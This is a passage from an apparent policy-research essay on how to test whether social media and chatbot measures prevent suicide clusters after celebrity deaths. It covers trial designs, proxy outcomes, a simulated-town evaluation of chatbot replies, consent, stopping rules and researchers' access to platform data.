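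Two teams can get opposite answers from the same deaths. Bridge and colleagues found a rise in suicides among boys aged 10 to 17 after the release of *13 Reasons Why* in April 2017. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, allowed for the national trend and found that the rise in April was no greater than the one in March, before anyone could watch the series. Romer also thought it odd that a story about a girl would affect boys more. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, rejected the reanalysis and replied that boys may also identify with her distress, and that they account for most suicides at that age. A company that can choose its statistical model after seeing the deaths can pick one that gives the result it wants.

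One celebrity suicide is probably too few to test a measure, which is the main reason to pool many under one plan, registered beforehand. The plan would set which deaths count (for example, by the number of news articles on the first day), the measure to test, the number of weeks and the analysis. After each qualifying death, software would randomly choose which regions get the measure. At South Korea's rates of 37 suicides a day and 13 celebrity suicides in 14 years, a trial would need about eight celebrity suicides to detect whether the measure halved a 13% rise in suicides over four weeks. That would take South Korea alone more than eight years, but several countries together could finish sooner.

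All the apps would have to use the same assignment. Otherwise, a teenager whose Instagram feed has the measure may still see the same posts on TikTok. A company might also leave after a bad result, so the plan should require it to hand over the data it already has. Of the four designs, this is the only one with a realistic chance of showing whether a crisis measure prevents deaths after celebrity suicides.

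### Outcomes that arrive sooner

Hospital visits for self-harm are the best substitute for deaths when testing a measure. The Australian sites had about 250 visits per 100,000 people a year, so a trial looking for a 13% difference in visits would need 2.5 million people in each group, instead of 45 million if it counted deaths. But a measure could help people who come to hospital after self-harm and do little for those who die by suicide, because the two groups differ. Of those who came to hospital, 57% were female, while 76% of those who died were male. Those who died were also 12 years older on average.

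Exposure to harmful posts is easier still to track, and a trial needs this data to confirm that the measure changed anything. But measured exposure on one app can also fall because users have moved to another app or to private messages, or have invented code words that the company's software misses. And removing the posts will not save anyone if they were not adding to the danger.

A rise or fall in helpline contact can be a good or a bad sign. Shaman and colleagues treat more calls as a sign of more suicidal thinking, while a company would like to treat them as a sign that its notice worked. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of research on *13 Reasons Why*, reports that conversations with an American crisis text line fell after the first season and rose after the second, perhaps because of publicity for sources of help. Calling does seem to help callers, since all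 nine helpline studies in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found less distress afterwards. But calls can double without any change in deaths if the additional callers were never likely to die by suicide, or if nobody answers.

A measure could reduce self-reported suicidal ideation, which seems closer to the outcome that matters, and still miss most of the people who will die. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. Outside psychiatric care, the figure was 78%. Some of them will have developed such thoughts later, since the cohort studies followed people for nine years on average. Reported ideation can also fall because users have learned that an honest answer leads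 to a call to their parents.

In every trial, researchers should ask mourners whether they felt silenced, because that is a possible harm, but the answers don't show whether the measure prevented deaths. A company could get a perfect score on this question by doing nothing, and a measure that saved lives might still upset some mourners. Researchers should ask close friends separately, because a survey of the whole school would mix a few people who lost their only place to grieve with hundreds who noticed no change.

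### A chatbot test with a whole town

Researchers can test a chatbot's conduct before anyone dies. The method used by Nepal and colleagues is a good starting point. They wrote 15 opening statements with clinicians and ran each one ten times on every chatbot. To test for clusters, researchers would need to simulate many people in the same town instead of one isolated user.

The town could have 200 simulated users and a fictional school, newspaper and set of web pages that the chatbot can search. A pupil dies on the first day. A false rumour about the cause appears on the second, the school issues a statement on the third, and another pupil dies on the ninth. The test ends after two weeks. The users include close friends, a former girlfriend, a teacher, a parent, curious strangers, and a boy who has a lot in common with the first pupil to die and never says he is struggling. They also talk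 to one another, so one user can share a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake and another can ask the chatbot to confirm it the next day.

Clinicians and people bereaved by suicide would score a sample of replies without knowing which company's chatbot wrote them. Software would compare all the replies across the town.

| Quality | What the scorers judge | What the software counts |
|---|---|---|
| Method details | Whether the reply reveals or hints at any | Users who received one |
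| Rumour | Whether it states anything the fictional sources do not support | The most users given the same false claim |
| Glorification | Whether it presents death as peace or escape | Tributes that repeat the same idea |
| Warmth | Whether a mourner would feel heard | Friends who received nearly identical condolences |
| Referral | Whether the suggestion suits this person | Users sent to the same counsellor in one afternoon |

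The software's column can distinguish between chatbots that have the same accuracy when each answer is scored separately. Suppose 40 users in each town ask what happened, and two chatbots are both 98% accurate. One makes scattered errors, while the other is right in 49 towns out of 50 but repeats an inaccurate web page to all 40 users in the fiftieth. The second is more dangerous, and researchers would have to run about 150 towns to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail even once.

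150 towns would produce too many conversations for people to read, so a language model would have to do most of the scoring. Nepal and colleagues' model matched a human on 90.9% of judgements, but only one person checked it, on 100 replies, so they could not tell how often two people would have agreed. A better check would have two clinicians and two bereaved people each score 500 replies, which would take 100 hours in total at three minutes a reply. The clinicians' scores should be kept separate from the bereaved people's, because an average would hide cases where clinicians like a reply that bereaved people find cold.

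The bereaved scorers should be volunteers whose loss is not recent and who can stop at any time. Researchers should test the app itself as well as the model behind it, and repeat the test for each new version. A second set of towns in which the pupils die in accidents would show whether the chatbot responds more coldly when a death is a suicide. The test's results can be used to keep a bad chatbot away from a bereaved school, but they cannot show that one with good scores saves lives.

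### Is a comparison group fair?

It seems cruel to withhold help from half a country during a crisis. In *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Gopinathan, Elgersma and colleagues (2025) surveyed Norwegian government agencies and found that this worry often hinders trials, as do laws on equal treatment. Under Norwegian insurance law, for example, a comparison group cannot receive less than people already get.

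That is a good minimum for a feed or chatbot as well. Everyone in the trial should keep the crisis line, the ban on method details and an urgent response to anyone in danger. The trial should vary only a measure whose benefit is uncertain, such as a pause on strangers' posts. The skills training at the start of this section shows that the comparison group is not necessarily worse off. The pause, for example, might cut off a lonely teenager from the only people who reply to her.

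Consent is harder to arrange. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out that social media users are rarely aware of companies' routine experiments, such as Facebook's test on emotions. For tests on sensitive subjects, it recommends informed consent, or a full explanation afterwards if telling people first would spoil the result. A company can't ask 45 million people individually on the night of a celebrity's death, but it could announce the programme every year, let users opt out, and have an independent ethics board approve the plan. Anything that changes what a bereaved teenager's friends can show her should require her individual agreement, and probably a parent's.

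People may dislike the trial anyway. Some psychologists have found that people rate an experiment as worse than either option it compares. Mazar and colleagues concluded that this aversion is not robust, but Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli point out that Mazar's own direct replication reproduced it (*No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, 2023). A company should expect objections and answer them before a crisis.

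### When to stop

A trial that checks its results after every celebrity's death and stops the first time they look good will often stop because of luck. Statisticians guard against this by requiring much stronger evidence at early checks. *A community intervention trial of multimodal suicide prevention program in Japan* used one such rule, the O'Brien-Fleming method, which allowed a 4.9% false-positive rate at the final analysis instead of the usual 5%.

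Death figures arrive too late to guide a decision to stop a trial during a crisis. The stopping rule has to use faster signs of harm, such as complaints from mourners, reports from schools and emergency visits. In the randomised trial of #chatsafe, Robinson and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and planned to consult a safety committee if more than 20% found a week's posts very distressing. A feed trial needs a lower threshold for close friends, who are few and have the most to lose. It should also require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success. An independent committee should decide whether to stop, and the company should not be able to overrule it.

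### Who can check the results

Independent researchers would need to know which regions had the measure and when, and how many posts of each kind the app showed there, but they would not need names. Even this data is hard to get. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. Boutopoulou was also lead author of a report for a British taskforce. According to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, the taskforce spent a year gathering evidence and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers.

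The EU has created a legal route for vetted researchers to request companies' internal data. Researchers had submitted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained any data by then, seven months after the process opened. The route may soon be useful for studying chatbots too. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine and has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties.

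### Studies under way

The #chatsafe trial is the closest to having a result. Half of its participants were to receive #chatsafe posts and the other half were to receive posts about sexual health, so that both groups got the same amount of attention. *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* reports that the team is preparing the results for publication.

The US National Institute of Mental Health is funding a larger study from September 2025 to June 2030, led by Nicholas Jacobson at Dartmouth. According to the website of C4TBH, a research centre there, the study will recruit 800 people aged 18 to 25 who already engage with suicide-related posts on X or Reddit. For 90 days, they will answer questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour three times a day. The researchers will then use participants' complete account histories to reconstruct their networks, and ask a panel of 60 people, including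 young adults who have been suicidal themselves, how to use the findings ethically.

With up to 216,000 sets of answers, the study could show whether suicidal thoughts rise within hours of a friend's post, which yearly surveys cannot. But it is not a trial, because nobody will change participants' feeds, and a group of 800 is far too small to study deaths. It also leaves out everyone under 18. The histories contain what participants posted, liked, answered and shared, but not the posts they scrolled past.
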